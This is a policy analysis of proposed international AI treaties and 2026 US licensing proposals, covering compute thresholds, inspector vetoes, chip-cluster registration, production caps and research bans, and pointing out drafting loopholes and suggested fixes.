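Suppose the model stops improving after 3 × 10²² FLOP. If the researchers want to lower the learning rate, they make the change and report it. If they want to replace the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into adjustments, the agreement has no rule for this unless the technical body approved the change beforehand. The cautious course is to stop, file a new report and wait for both inspectors again, since the remaining 2 × 10²² FLOP is above the monitored threshold. If the new optimiser is not on the whitelist, the researchers cannot use it until the technical body adds it.

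However, the university could do the last 9 × 10²¹ FLOP as a separate run, without approval or a whitelist, because the agreement does not add successive runs together.

How well inspectors can supervise a training run depends on how many chips it uses. The times below scale up Scher and colleagues' estimates, which assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed.

| H100s | Time to perform 5 × 10²² FLOP |
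|---|---|
| 16 | 37 days |
| 100 | 6 days |
| 1,000 | 14 hours |
| 10,000 | 84 minutes |
| 100,000 | 8 minutes |

If a training run uses a hundred chips, the technical body has several days to examine a checkpoint and order a pause. If the same run used ten thousand chips, it would probably finish before anyone had tested the first checkpoint. The inspectors could approve a fast run only on the condition that the developer uses fewer chips, or stops at fixed points and waits for test results. The agreement allows them to demand such changes but does not require them to.

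The procedure is also expensive for small projects. MIRI estimates that a run at the ceiling costs about a million dollars, which would put the computing for the university's run at about $50,000. Two foreign inspectors and a review of eight terabytes of data could easily cost more than the training. The drafters accept this burden partly because they expect some progress in AI methods to continue despite the bans, and reviewing medium-sized runs would help the technical body notice it.

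### The whitelist and other grounds for refusal

The MIRI agreement states only one ground on which the technical body may deny a run, insufficient access to the data. The whitelist implies another, because inspectors must verify that the code uses only listed techniques. But the American and Chinese inspectors have wider power than these grounds suggest, because the text does not require them to give a reason or to decide by a certain date. Two honest inspectors could follow the rules, read the same code and data, and still disagree, with one refusing to sign because the data contained a few thousand chemistry papers. Outsiders can easily check whether a run had both signatures, but a developer cannot tell from the text whether it will get them.

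A whitelist reverses the usual burden in regulation by forbidding every technique until the technical body lists it. Inspectors then only have to check whether a method is on the list, not whether it is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would also treat an unlisted method as evidence that somebody had done restricted research. A researcher who honestly submitted code containing an innocent improvement could therefore come under suspicion.

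The agreement contains no whitelist entries, so the list's precision would depend on how the technical body wrote them. An entry for "gradient descent", the general procedure behind almost all modern training, would permit thousands of variants, including some not yet invented. An entry for one version of one optimiser would force researchers to seek approval for trivial changes. The agreement's definition of methods used for frontier models includes data curation and ways of dividing work between chips, so a strict body could also list permitted ways of filtering text. Because either the United States or China could veto an addition, the list would probably grow slowly, which suits drafters who want methods to stop changing.

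Under the 2023 draft, a government could refuse a run for almost any reason, since the draft does not define "appropriate" and nobody outside the country reviews the decision. The book draft gives developers more protection. The only ground for refusal named in its Article IV is inadequate data access, and a state can at least appeal against delay.

### Runs that exceed their estimate

A developer can easily exceed its estimate by accident. Under the MIRI agreement, the consequences depend on whether the run crosses one of the thresholds.

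If the university planned a run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP and therefore did not report it, but the run then passed 10²² FLOP, Article IV.2(g) would require Brazil's government to halt and report the run once it found out. The university could resume only with the technical body's approval. The same rule applies to a run that passes the ceiling. For that case, the 2023 draft requires states to develop and test emergency plans to stop a run "before or immediately after" it crosses the ceiling.

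The MIRI agreement requires developers to estimate the compute a training run will use, but it has no rule for a run that exceeds the estimate and stays within the same band. A university could receive approval for 5 × 10²² FLOP and use 9 × 10²³, eighteen times as much, without crossing a threshold. The technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities, but the agreement does not list exceeding the estimate as a reason for one.

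Inspectors could close the gap by writing a maximum into each approval, with a margin for honest error. If they accepted a 30 per cent margin, as the European Commission does for reported compute, the university would have to stop and report again at 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. Without a written maximum, a developer who expected objections to a large run could submit a low estimate and keep training, and it would be hard to prove that the estimate was deliberately low.

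### The American and Chinese vetoes

Nothing in the text prevents either inspector from refusing a harmless run simply to hold back a rival's industry. A Chinese inspector could refuse an American company's translation model, and an American inspector could retaliate by refusing a Chinese one.

If the other state's inspector refused a training run, a state could complain under Article XI of the agreement. The other state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain its decision within five days. If that did not settle the dispute, the complaint would go to the Executive Council. But the council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and all its proactive decisions require consensus. The state that refused the run could therefore block any decision to overrule its own inspector.

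The threat of retaliation would restrain the United States and China to some extent, because each would want approval for its own runs. The threat works best if they value such runs about equally. A country with a large lead in existing models could tolerate a stalemate in which nobody trained anything new above 10²² FLOP, since its companies could keep selling their older models. Brazil has no seat on the council, so it cannot threaten to refuse American or Chinese runs.

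Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement mainly on political grounds. They argue that no agreement would work without both countries, and that each will insist on verification by its own people instead of trusting an international staff. These reasons support letting each country inspect more strongly than they support letting each refuse without explanation, because a treaty could let a country check that a run was within the rules and then require it to approve the run. A clause requiring refusals to be made in writing, on listed grounds and within a fixed number of days would keep the inspections and remove much of the opportunity for abuse.

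The agreement allows the technical body to create a presumption of approval for some safe kinds of work in the band. But the presumption covers only the body's own approval, and Article IV.2(b) separately requires approval from the two inspectors. On a literal reading, an inspector could still refuse a medical model that the body had presumed safe.

Inspection also exposes a developer's code and data to a competitor's government. The drafters acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their safeguards are supervised access, logs and the ban on removing storage devices, but these can't stop an inspector from remembering a good idea. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Under the book draft, the agency would keep information about a declared run to itself unless it found a violation. That protects trade secrets better, but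 a suspicious government would have to trust the agency's judgement.

The veto that lets a single country prevent a training run from starting can also keep one going. The technical body issues pause orders, but under Article III either member of the Executive Council may veto the body's decisions. If a checkpoint from an American run alarmed the body's staff, the United States could apparently veto the order to pause it. This is a serious flaw in a treaty meant to stop dangerous training, and excluding pause orders from the veto would fix it.

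### Audits with a power to pause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have public AI safety institutes test models above the threshold during development, rather than have inspectors approve runs in advance. The institutes would test at intervals they had approved, with at least partial access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that development paused.

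This avoids having to predict a model's abilities before training, but the outline is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. In the next sentence, states pause development if the institutes "determine" that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an institute tests a model and cannot decide either way, it should stop the developer under the first wording but cannot under the second.

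Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, as Scholefield and colleagues' review shows. Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough that a positive result would persuade policymakers to step in, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil argue in an earlier paper that developers should have to supply evidence of safety, as in other high-risk industries, but they concede that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. If a treaty put the whole burden on developers today, its audits would almost amount to a ban, but if institutes had to prove danger, many dangerous models might pass because the tests were poor.

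The outline suggests making "unacceptable" more precise by having institutes require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a stated level. For comparison, the US nuclear regulator set a goal that a reactor core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nuclear engineers can calculate such a figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a new AI model, so an institute that required a figure could not check it in the same way.

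National rivalry would also affect this treaty. Security rules may allow only the home country's institute to examine a model closely, so American officials, for example, would have to trust a Chinese institute's audit of a Chinese model. The MIRI agreement avoids this by sending inspectors from both countries. Scholefield and colleagues note that China had no single official institute in early 2025, although five Chinese bodies together did similar work.

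### Licensing proposals of 2026

The American debate in 2026 concerned domestic government powers. In June, Anthropic published a framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would require developers to issue regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

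Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and control of the pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

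The government's power to block a training run resembles the MIRI inspectors' power to refuse one, but training could go ahead unless the government objected, and China would have no say. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by the United States alone would achieve little, since they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and they conclude that China has to join the halt. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, which would make it very hard to negotiate a treaty that gave Chinese inspectors access to American training code.

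A waiting period limits how often companies can move to a new generation of model, but not how much stronger each generation can be. Even if training took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit companies to four to six generations a year. The length of a wait is easy to measure from dated records if the law specifies when it begins. It is harder to determine whether a new model is "much stronger", and OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed within days about the best common measure of capability. A company could also divide one large improvement into several smaller ones, none of which would trigger the wait.

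*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. His essay also disclosed a training delay at the company, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A company that delays voluntarily gives its competitors time to catch up, which is a reason for a law that applies to all of them.

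Treaty drafters could adopt Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. It would add little to the MIRI agreement, which already forbids the large runs he wants to space out. It would be more useful in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, where a developer could otherwise start using a model for further research before the institutes had finished testing it. Whether the period is long enough depends on how quickly testing reveals a dangerous ability.

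## Limits on AI chip clusters, stockpiles and production

Inspectors can approve or refuse a training run only if they know about it. A developer who plans to break the rules will not report the run, so the three drafts with operative articles also regulate the chips that a large run needs. Aguirre concludes that chips, as physical objects, are easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, and Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude the same in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

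Limits on hardware also slow down training. With only a few chips, a developer would need years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give employees, suppliers and intelligence agencies time to notice. The MIRI agreement therefore lets people keep small groups of chips without supervision and requires states to declare and monitor every larger group.

### Covered clusters and H100-equivalents

The agreement measures the speed of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a "Total Processing Performance" (TPP) of 15,840. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

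TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (a multiplication followed by an addition) that the chip performs per second, in trillions. An H100 performs 495 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. In 8-bit arithmetic it performs twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same.

Under Article II, a covered chip cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

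- They are in the same physical location.
- The bandwidth between their separate servers, added together, exceeds 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- A network lets them perform workloads together.

Bandwidth matters because chips training a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its parameters. For a model with 11 billion parameters, one full exchange in 16-bit numbers is 176 gigabits, which takes about seven seconds at 25 Gbit/s and about three minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that.

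They chose sixteen H100s partly because of how long a secret run would take:

1. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second.
2. At half of full speed, which the drafters call "realistic but optimistic", they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶.
3. They reach 10²² FLOP, where the monitored band begins, in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
4. They reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred times as long, or two years.

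A well-run cluster could be quicker. At 80 per cent of full speed, sixteen H100s would reach the ceiling in about fifteen months.

This limit on speed protects the ceiling much better than it protects the monitored band. An undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in one year at half speed. Such a run needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but they could not learn from any register that the chips existed.

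The book draft sets the same cluster size. A footnote to its *Article II* adds that sixteen is twice the number the book described as clearly safe, but probably still safe for some time. Eight H100s would need four years to reach the ceiling. Scher and colleagues also mention eight as a possible later limit, but chose sixteen partly because smaller clusters are so hard to find.

### Hard cases for the cluster definition

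The definition is clear for any large data centre but less clear for small holdings, whose owners are the ones who would need to consult it.

| Holding | H100-equivalents | Covered cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers in one office | 16 | No, but the text does not clearly permit it either |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building | 24 | Yes |
| Two sites with ten H100s each and a 10 Gbit/s link between them | 20 | Only if they work together |
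| A gaming café with fifty RTX 4090 graphics cards | About 17 | Depends on an unwritten annex |
| Eight of Google's TPUv7 chips in one room | About 18 | Yes |

Neither Article II nor Article V covers a holding of exactly 16 H100-equivalents. Article II applies to clusters "greater than 16 H100-equivalents", while Article V lets owners keep chips outside declared facilities if their capacity is "less than 16". The sensible reading is that an owner may keep whatever Article II does not cover, and changing Article V to "16 or less" would make this explicit. The slip matters a little because two standard H100 servers add up to exactly 16.

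The three eight-chip servers in the draft's own example would count as a covered cluster even if they weren't cabled together and had different owners. If three firms in an office tower each bought one, the tower would contain a covered cluster with no single owner, and the state would have to find out about all three servers to know that the cluster existed. The opening words of the definition are broader still. Any seventeen H100s in seventeen different cities are literally a "set of AI chips" with more than the permitted capacity. That cannot be the intended meaning, since Article V allows small separate holdings. Deleting the words "any set of AI chips or" would solve the problem.

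When two sites have a slow link between them, an inspector has to find out what the chips are doing. If they train one model together, the third condition makes them a covered cluster, but if each site serves its own customers, they are two small holdings. The bandwidth rule adds up the bandwidth between all the servers, so three servers in three towns, with a 10 Gbit/s link between each pair, have a total of 30 Gbit/s and would count as a cluster although every link is well below 25 Gbit/s. The text also does not specify whether to count a link's capacity or its actual traffic, or whether to count both directions.

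The rule may also become less effective over time. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to spread training over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that governments would then have to supervise small data centres as well as large ones. In that case, a slow link would no longer prevent two sites from training a model together, and inspectors would depend on the third condition, which is the hardest to check.

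#### Gaming cards and newer chips

The agreement defines AI chips by their main purpose, which would exempt gaming cards, but it also lists GPUs as AI chips and accounts for repurposed hardware. The drafters' commentary supports the wider reading, since it would require monitoring of any chips above the limit that could be configured to train or run AI.

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's 2022 gaming card, has about a third of the speed of an H100, so 48 of them just exceed the limit of sixteen H100s. If the limit covers gaming cards, the owner of a café with fifty RTX 4090s would have to declare it as an AI facility and admit inspectors. If it doesn't, anyone could buy the same speed as sixteen H100s without supervision. At the card's launch price of about $1,600, that would cost less than $80,000, compared with $500,000 for the H100s. Gaming cards are worse for training than their speed suggests because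 they have less memory and slower connections, but the limit is based only on speed. Scher and colleagues expect governments to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so buyers of single gaming cards would go unnoticed.

The limit works well for chips newer than the H100 because it counts speed, not the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. Seven of them are therefore enough for a covered cluster. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 most of it. A company that buys a single modern server may be over the limit. The drafters wanted a threshold that ordinary people would rarely reach, but more of them will reach it as fast chips become cheaper.

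The agreement's two measures of speed can also give different results. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed and finds that the choice of format seldom matters, because most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long. But a chip that performed 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and only 500 trillion 16-bit ones would equal half an H100 by 16-bit speed and two H100s by TPP in 8-bit arithmetic. Sixteen such chips would be either 8 or 32 H100-equivalents, and Article II does not specify which measure decides. The agreement already tells inspectors to use the higher figure when they count FLOP, and it could apply the same rule here.

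### Declaring, moving and destroying chips

Article V sets out what states must do with covered clusters:

- Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state locates all of them and consolidates them in facilities that it has declared to the technical body.
- By the same deadline it submits a register with the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
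- It gives 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips. The technical body has to approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch.
- It treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction.

Governments can consolidate chips without taking ownership of them. A large data centre can keep its location and owner if inspectors can monitor it. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could offer cheap electricity in return, or buy the chips. They note that the US government could compel a sale if it paid fair compensation.

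The register is one of the easiest parts of the agreement to check. An inspector can check the chips in a building against a list of serial numbers. The rule on broken chips prevents an owner from claiming that missing chips failed and were scrapped. However, inspectors cannot tell from the register whether the state owns other chips that it left out.

#### The 120-day deadline

Scher and colleagues also publish a timetable for finding clusters, which starts with the largest. The training times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half speed.

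| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned date for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The order of work is sensible. For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the planned date falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited training run. Clusters of 100,000 chips could finish one long before the end of the first day, but governments would already know about them.

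It does not fit Article V, however, which gives states 120 days for all covered clusters. The drafters expect owners to have reported their clusters by day 100, but expect the authorities to need up to two years to track down those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Even reported chips might not be moved in time, because states may have to build more data-centre space to hold them. On a literal reading, almost every large country would be in breach of the agreement on day 121, and the United States and China, which distrust each other, could truthfully accuse each other of violating it.

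Scher and colleagues consider staged deadlines, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and a further 30 days for those above 10,000, but worry that this would give states more time to hide chips. It might be better to keep the 120-day deadline for every cluster a state knows about and require it to register any others within a week or two of finding them.

#### Transfers

The register covers only chips in covered clusters, but the notice rule applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips". A student could keep one second-hand H100 for years without telling anyone but would need the technical body's approval to sell it. The rule sets no deadline for the technical body's answer.

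The number of transfers would be very large. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is nearly 9,000 a day from one supplier. The technical body would have to approve chips in batches, and an annex would need to set rules for batch approval. Article VI makes approval easier by creating a presumption of approval for chip sales within and between member states.

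#### Checking what declared chips do

Article VII of the agreement requires continuous on-site verification so that inspectors can find out what registered chips are doing. Inspectors might use cameras, measure electricity use, or rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results match. They might also replace fast cables with slow ones, which would hinder training more than inference because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth. If the technical body decides that these measures do not give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

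That last rule could be the most expensive in the agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, though they probably could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about on-site inspectors, but they too think that chips may have to stay off until better technology exists. Before their governments signed, the companies that run chatbots on those chips would want to know how many would have to stay off, and for how long.

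### "Large concentrations" in the 2023 draft

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 compute-cap draft sets no cluster size and contains no register or rule on transfers. It would require each state to report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to the relevant international authorities, but it does not define "large". One government could report every site with a hundred chips and another only those with a hundred thousand, without either being dishonest. The second could leave out a site with a thousand H100s, which can reach the draft's compute cap in less than a month.

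The definition of advanced hardware covers "powerful" chips that a developer can use to make AI systems above the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. One H100 at full speed reaches that threshold in about 12 days, or 23 if inspectors convert its 16-bit operations to 32-bit ones. An RTX 4090 takes five weeks without the conversion.

Because the definition has no time limit, even a processor that performs one trillion operations per second would qualify after 32 years if the definition did not include the word "powerful". The MIRI agreement avoids this problem by limiting speed, so nobody has to decide how long a hypothetical developer might run the hardware.

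The 2023 draft requires reporting that would let outsiders verify declared sites and detect "undeclared or secret facilities", where chips could be hidden. But it leaves the methods to an inspection protocol and an international agency, both of which states would still have to negotiate.

### The world's stock and the smallest site anyone can find

The number of chips that states would have to account for is growing quickly. The Decoder reported more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) gives 17.1 million in its annual AI Index, and Epoch AI counted 20.2 million as of the end of March. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year Epoch AI has measured. At that rate the stock would have reached about 39 million by early December 2026. The true figure could be well above or below this, since Epoch AI's estimates are typically uncertain by a factor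 of about 1.5 in either direction. They also cover only the largest designers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for Nvidia chips leaves out gaming cards.

If a register of 39 million H100-equivalents missed 0.1 per cent of them, 39,000 would go untracked. A state that had these in one place could reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues make this point against plans that would track only new chips. The danger depends on the number of untracked chips, which can stay large even though newly made chips soon outnumber old ones.

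Researchers outside government have become better at finding data centres. Epoch AI launched its public database in late 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 2026 it covered 99 sites with an estimated 46 per cent (uncertainty range 30 to 79 per cent). Part of the increase in coverage comes from the growth of the biggest sites. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

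Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, has warned that its search may miss obscure data centres, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A site just below 100 megawatts could therefore hold about 70,000 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI ceiling in four hours.

Governments have better tools than volunteers with satellite pictures. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard different sizes of cluster would be for them to find:

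- At 100,000 H100-equivalents, a site is easy to find from its buildings and power lines, and is often in the news.
- At 10,000, intelligence services can probably find it. To avoid mistaking a data centre for some other heavy user of electricity, inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter and desalination plant.
- At 1,000, the drafters are unsure. Satellites help only a little, and measurements of electricity use do not help.
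- Below 100, finding a cluster may be quite difficult. Foreign inspectors would depend on sales records, informers and knowledge of the black market.

At the lower end, the search therefore relies on incomplete paperwork. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Trade statistics offer some support for the lower figure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At 2025 prices, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s. Even if the Chinese government wanted to submit an honest register, it might not know where all of these chips were.

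### New chips and limits on production

Article VI of the MIRI agreement would keep the number of missing chips from growing. The technical body would coordinate monitoring of every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster. Monitoring would also cover the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers package with AI processors. A factory that cannot be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

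Few factories make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. They add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at over 60 per cent and describes Huawei's as small but growing. Monitoring would work best if it started before China's industry built many more plants. It would also need Taiwan's cooperation, and the drafters suggest a special arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

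The article's rule on monitoring new chips probably reaches further than intended. Monitoring lasts "until they are installed in declared CCCs" (covered clusters). Taken literally, this means every new AI chip would have to go into a declared cluster, and nobody could buy one for the small private holdings that Article V permits. If gaming cards count as AI chips, shops could no longer sell new ones.

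Under the other phrase, states would need authorisation to export even non-AI chips to countries outside the agreement if the chips were made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. The processors in modern phones easily meet that standard. The article does not specify whether a chip inside a finished phone counts, so a phone maker could not tell whether it needed permission for each shipment.

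#### An optional cap

None of the three texts fixes a maximum for the world's stock of chips. The closest provision is Article VI, paragraph 7 of the MIRI agreement, under which the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The aim is to prevent a state from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and racing to superintelligence before anyone could stop it. A limit should allow for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion". The council's consensus rule would let the United States or China block any limit that hurt its own industry.

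Even a limit that allowed enough production to replace existing chips would be a severe cut. If the stock is about 39 million H100-equivalents and chips last five years, replacement requires about 8 million a year. The industry has probably added about three times as many over the past year. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and four quarters at that rate would use up the allowance.

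The paragraph also doesn't specify a unit for the cap, which manufacturers could exploit. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65 per cent in number of chips but doubled in computing power, because the company had moved to faster models. Under a cap on the number of chips, a manufacturer could keep adding computing power every year by switching to faster chips. The agreement's separate ban on designing better chips would slow this down, but faster designs already exist. A cap in H100-equivalents would prevent it, provided that the drafters decided which of their two measures of speed applies.

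## Bans on research that makes AI cheaper to train

A ceiling on compute permits more capable models whenever somebody finds a way to train with less compute. Scher and colleagues point out that the same progress undermines the limit on unmonitored chips. If training efficiency triples each year, as they assume, the largest cluster that states could safely leave unmonitored would shrink from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years, and eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry that efficiency could improve suddenly, and that kinds of AI other than neural networks might need far less compute. The MIRI agreement therefore restricts research as well as training.

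Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a limit on compute might slow research without any further rule. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the experiments took in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could perform in eleven hours. About half of the improvements needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and the MIRI agreement lets anyone keep nearly twice that many without supervision. A cap on total compute at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have allowed about half of the improvements.

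These figures are probably too low, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Barnett also found that the compute behind new improvements grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical improvement would need around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap would then slow research more. But researchers under a cap would probably look for ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett concludes that compute caps need support from other measures, such as laws.

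### Drafts that leave research alone

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 compute-cap draft does not restrict research that makes AI cheaper to train. Article I defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that makes advanced AI cheaper to develop or more capable, but no operative article uses the term, so the definition has no legal effect. The draft relies instead on yearly reviews of its thresholds. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), another proposal, similarly calls for monitoring rules flexible enough to account for better algorithms.

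Governments seldom try to steer research on algorithms, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) attributes to political and practical obstacles, including worries about innovation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) proposes a pause in which inspectors count chips, training takes place only in audited clusters, and each side makes its research transparent. This would avoid the need to define forbidden research, but each side could use the other's discoveries. The paper's example assumes that a country six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, the spread of advances from elsewhere. Transparency would presumably increase diffusion, and it would help a party that cheats as much as one that complies.

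### Article VIII of the MIRI agreement

Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" its capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs
- decentralised training methods, which could let developers build ASI outside monitored sites, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
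- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The drafters include chip design partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. An opening sentence limits all four categories to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification.

The technical body's Research Controls division then classifies each restricted activity as controlled or banned. A state must monitor controlled research and let the division review it, and it must prevent banned research. The article gives no criterion for choosing between the two, so a state that signed would not know how much research it had agreed to ban.

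States may not support banned research in any way, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long because developers could otherwise avoid the ban by splitting a project across countries. The drafters give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

Research on specific applications stays legal if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI. The drafters want to encourage work on drug discovery, climate models and robots for particular tasks. But their examples also include "scientific discovery", a term so broad that a company could apply it to an AI system that does research in every field, including AI. The condition about general capabilities should still exclude such a system, but the example would give the company an argument for allowing it. Removing the example would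 not hinder honest scientists.

*Article VIII* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would raise capability or efficiency, however small the gain. It also covers all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, with no exception for specific applications. The MIRI revision narrowed the ban by adding words of degree such as "significantly", which inspectors can interpret differently.

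### Hard cases

**A better optimiser for medical imaging.** Suppose a hospital team invents an optimiser that halves the compute needed to train its tumour detector. The team's purpose fits the MIRI agreement's exception, but the optimiser may also work on language models, in which case it could advance general capabilities. The team could find out only by training a general-purpose model with it, and that experiment might itself be restricted research. It is also unclear whether halving the compute counts as a dramatic reduction. If efficiency triples each year, a halving equals about eight months of ordinary progress. The book draft clearly restricts the optimiser, because its definition of frontier methods explicitly includes optimisers and any gain in efficiency is enough.

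Suppose a researcher shows that removing near-duplicate web pages saves 10 per cent of training compute. The MIRI agreement's definition of frontier methods includes data curation, but its Article VIII does not use the term. One inspector could treat the definition as a guide, and another could conclude that the drafters left data curation out on purpose. A 10 per cent saving is also unlikely to count as dramatic. But twelve such papers, if their savings combined, would cut training compute by a factor of about 3.5, which is more than a year of ordinary progress. The agreement has no rule for adding small improvements together, so a laboratory could publish a large one in pieces.

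If a mathematician found a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, the main operation in a neural network, Article VIII probably wouldn't apply at publication, because the result isn't AI research. Cases like this are likely. Nine of the 36 improvements in Barnett's list used almost no compute to develop, and several performed the same calculation more efficiently. An engineer who later adapted the theorem to training could be doing restricted research, but by then the theorem would be in journals and lecture notes. The article has no rule for knowledge that is already public when the division decides to ban it.

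These problems affect chips less. The article covers any manufacturing advance relevant to AI, which could include a new process for phone processors, but an inspector can at least examine the product. Chip research also has places to monitor that algorithm research lacks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests watching the few companies that make chip-design software and the few that manufacture advanced chips.

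Scher's 2026 paper leaves open which research a treaty should restrict, but it suggests that laboratories doing controlled research register their plans in advance. This would prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. Reviewers would still have to predict what a project might lead to, which Scher acknowledges is inherently difficult.

### Checking on researchers

Article IX of the MIRI agreement sets out how states would enforce the ban. Each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and imposes penalties. The agency would also provide a secure way for researchers to report accidental discoveries if they realise what they have found.

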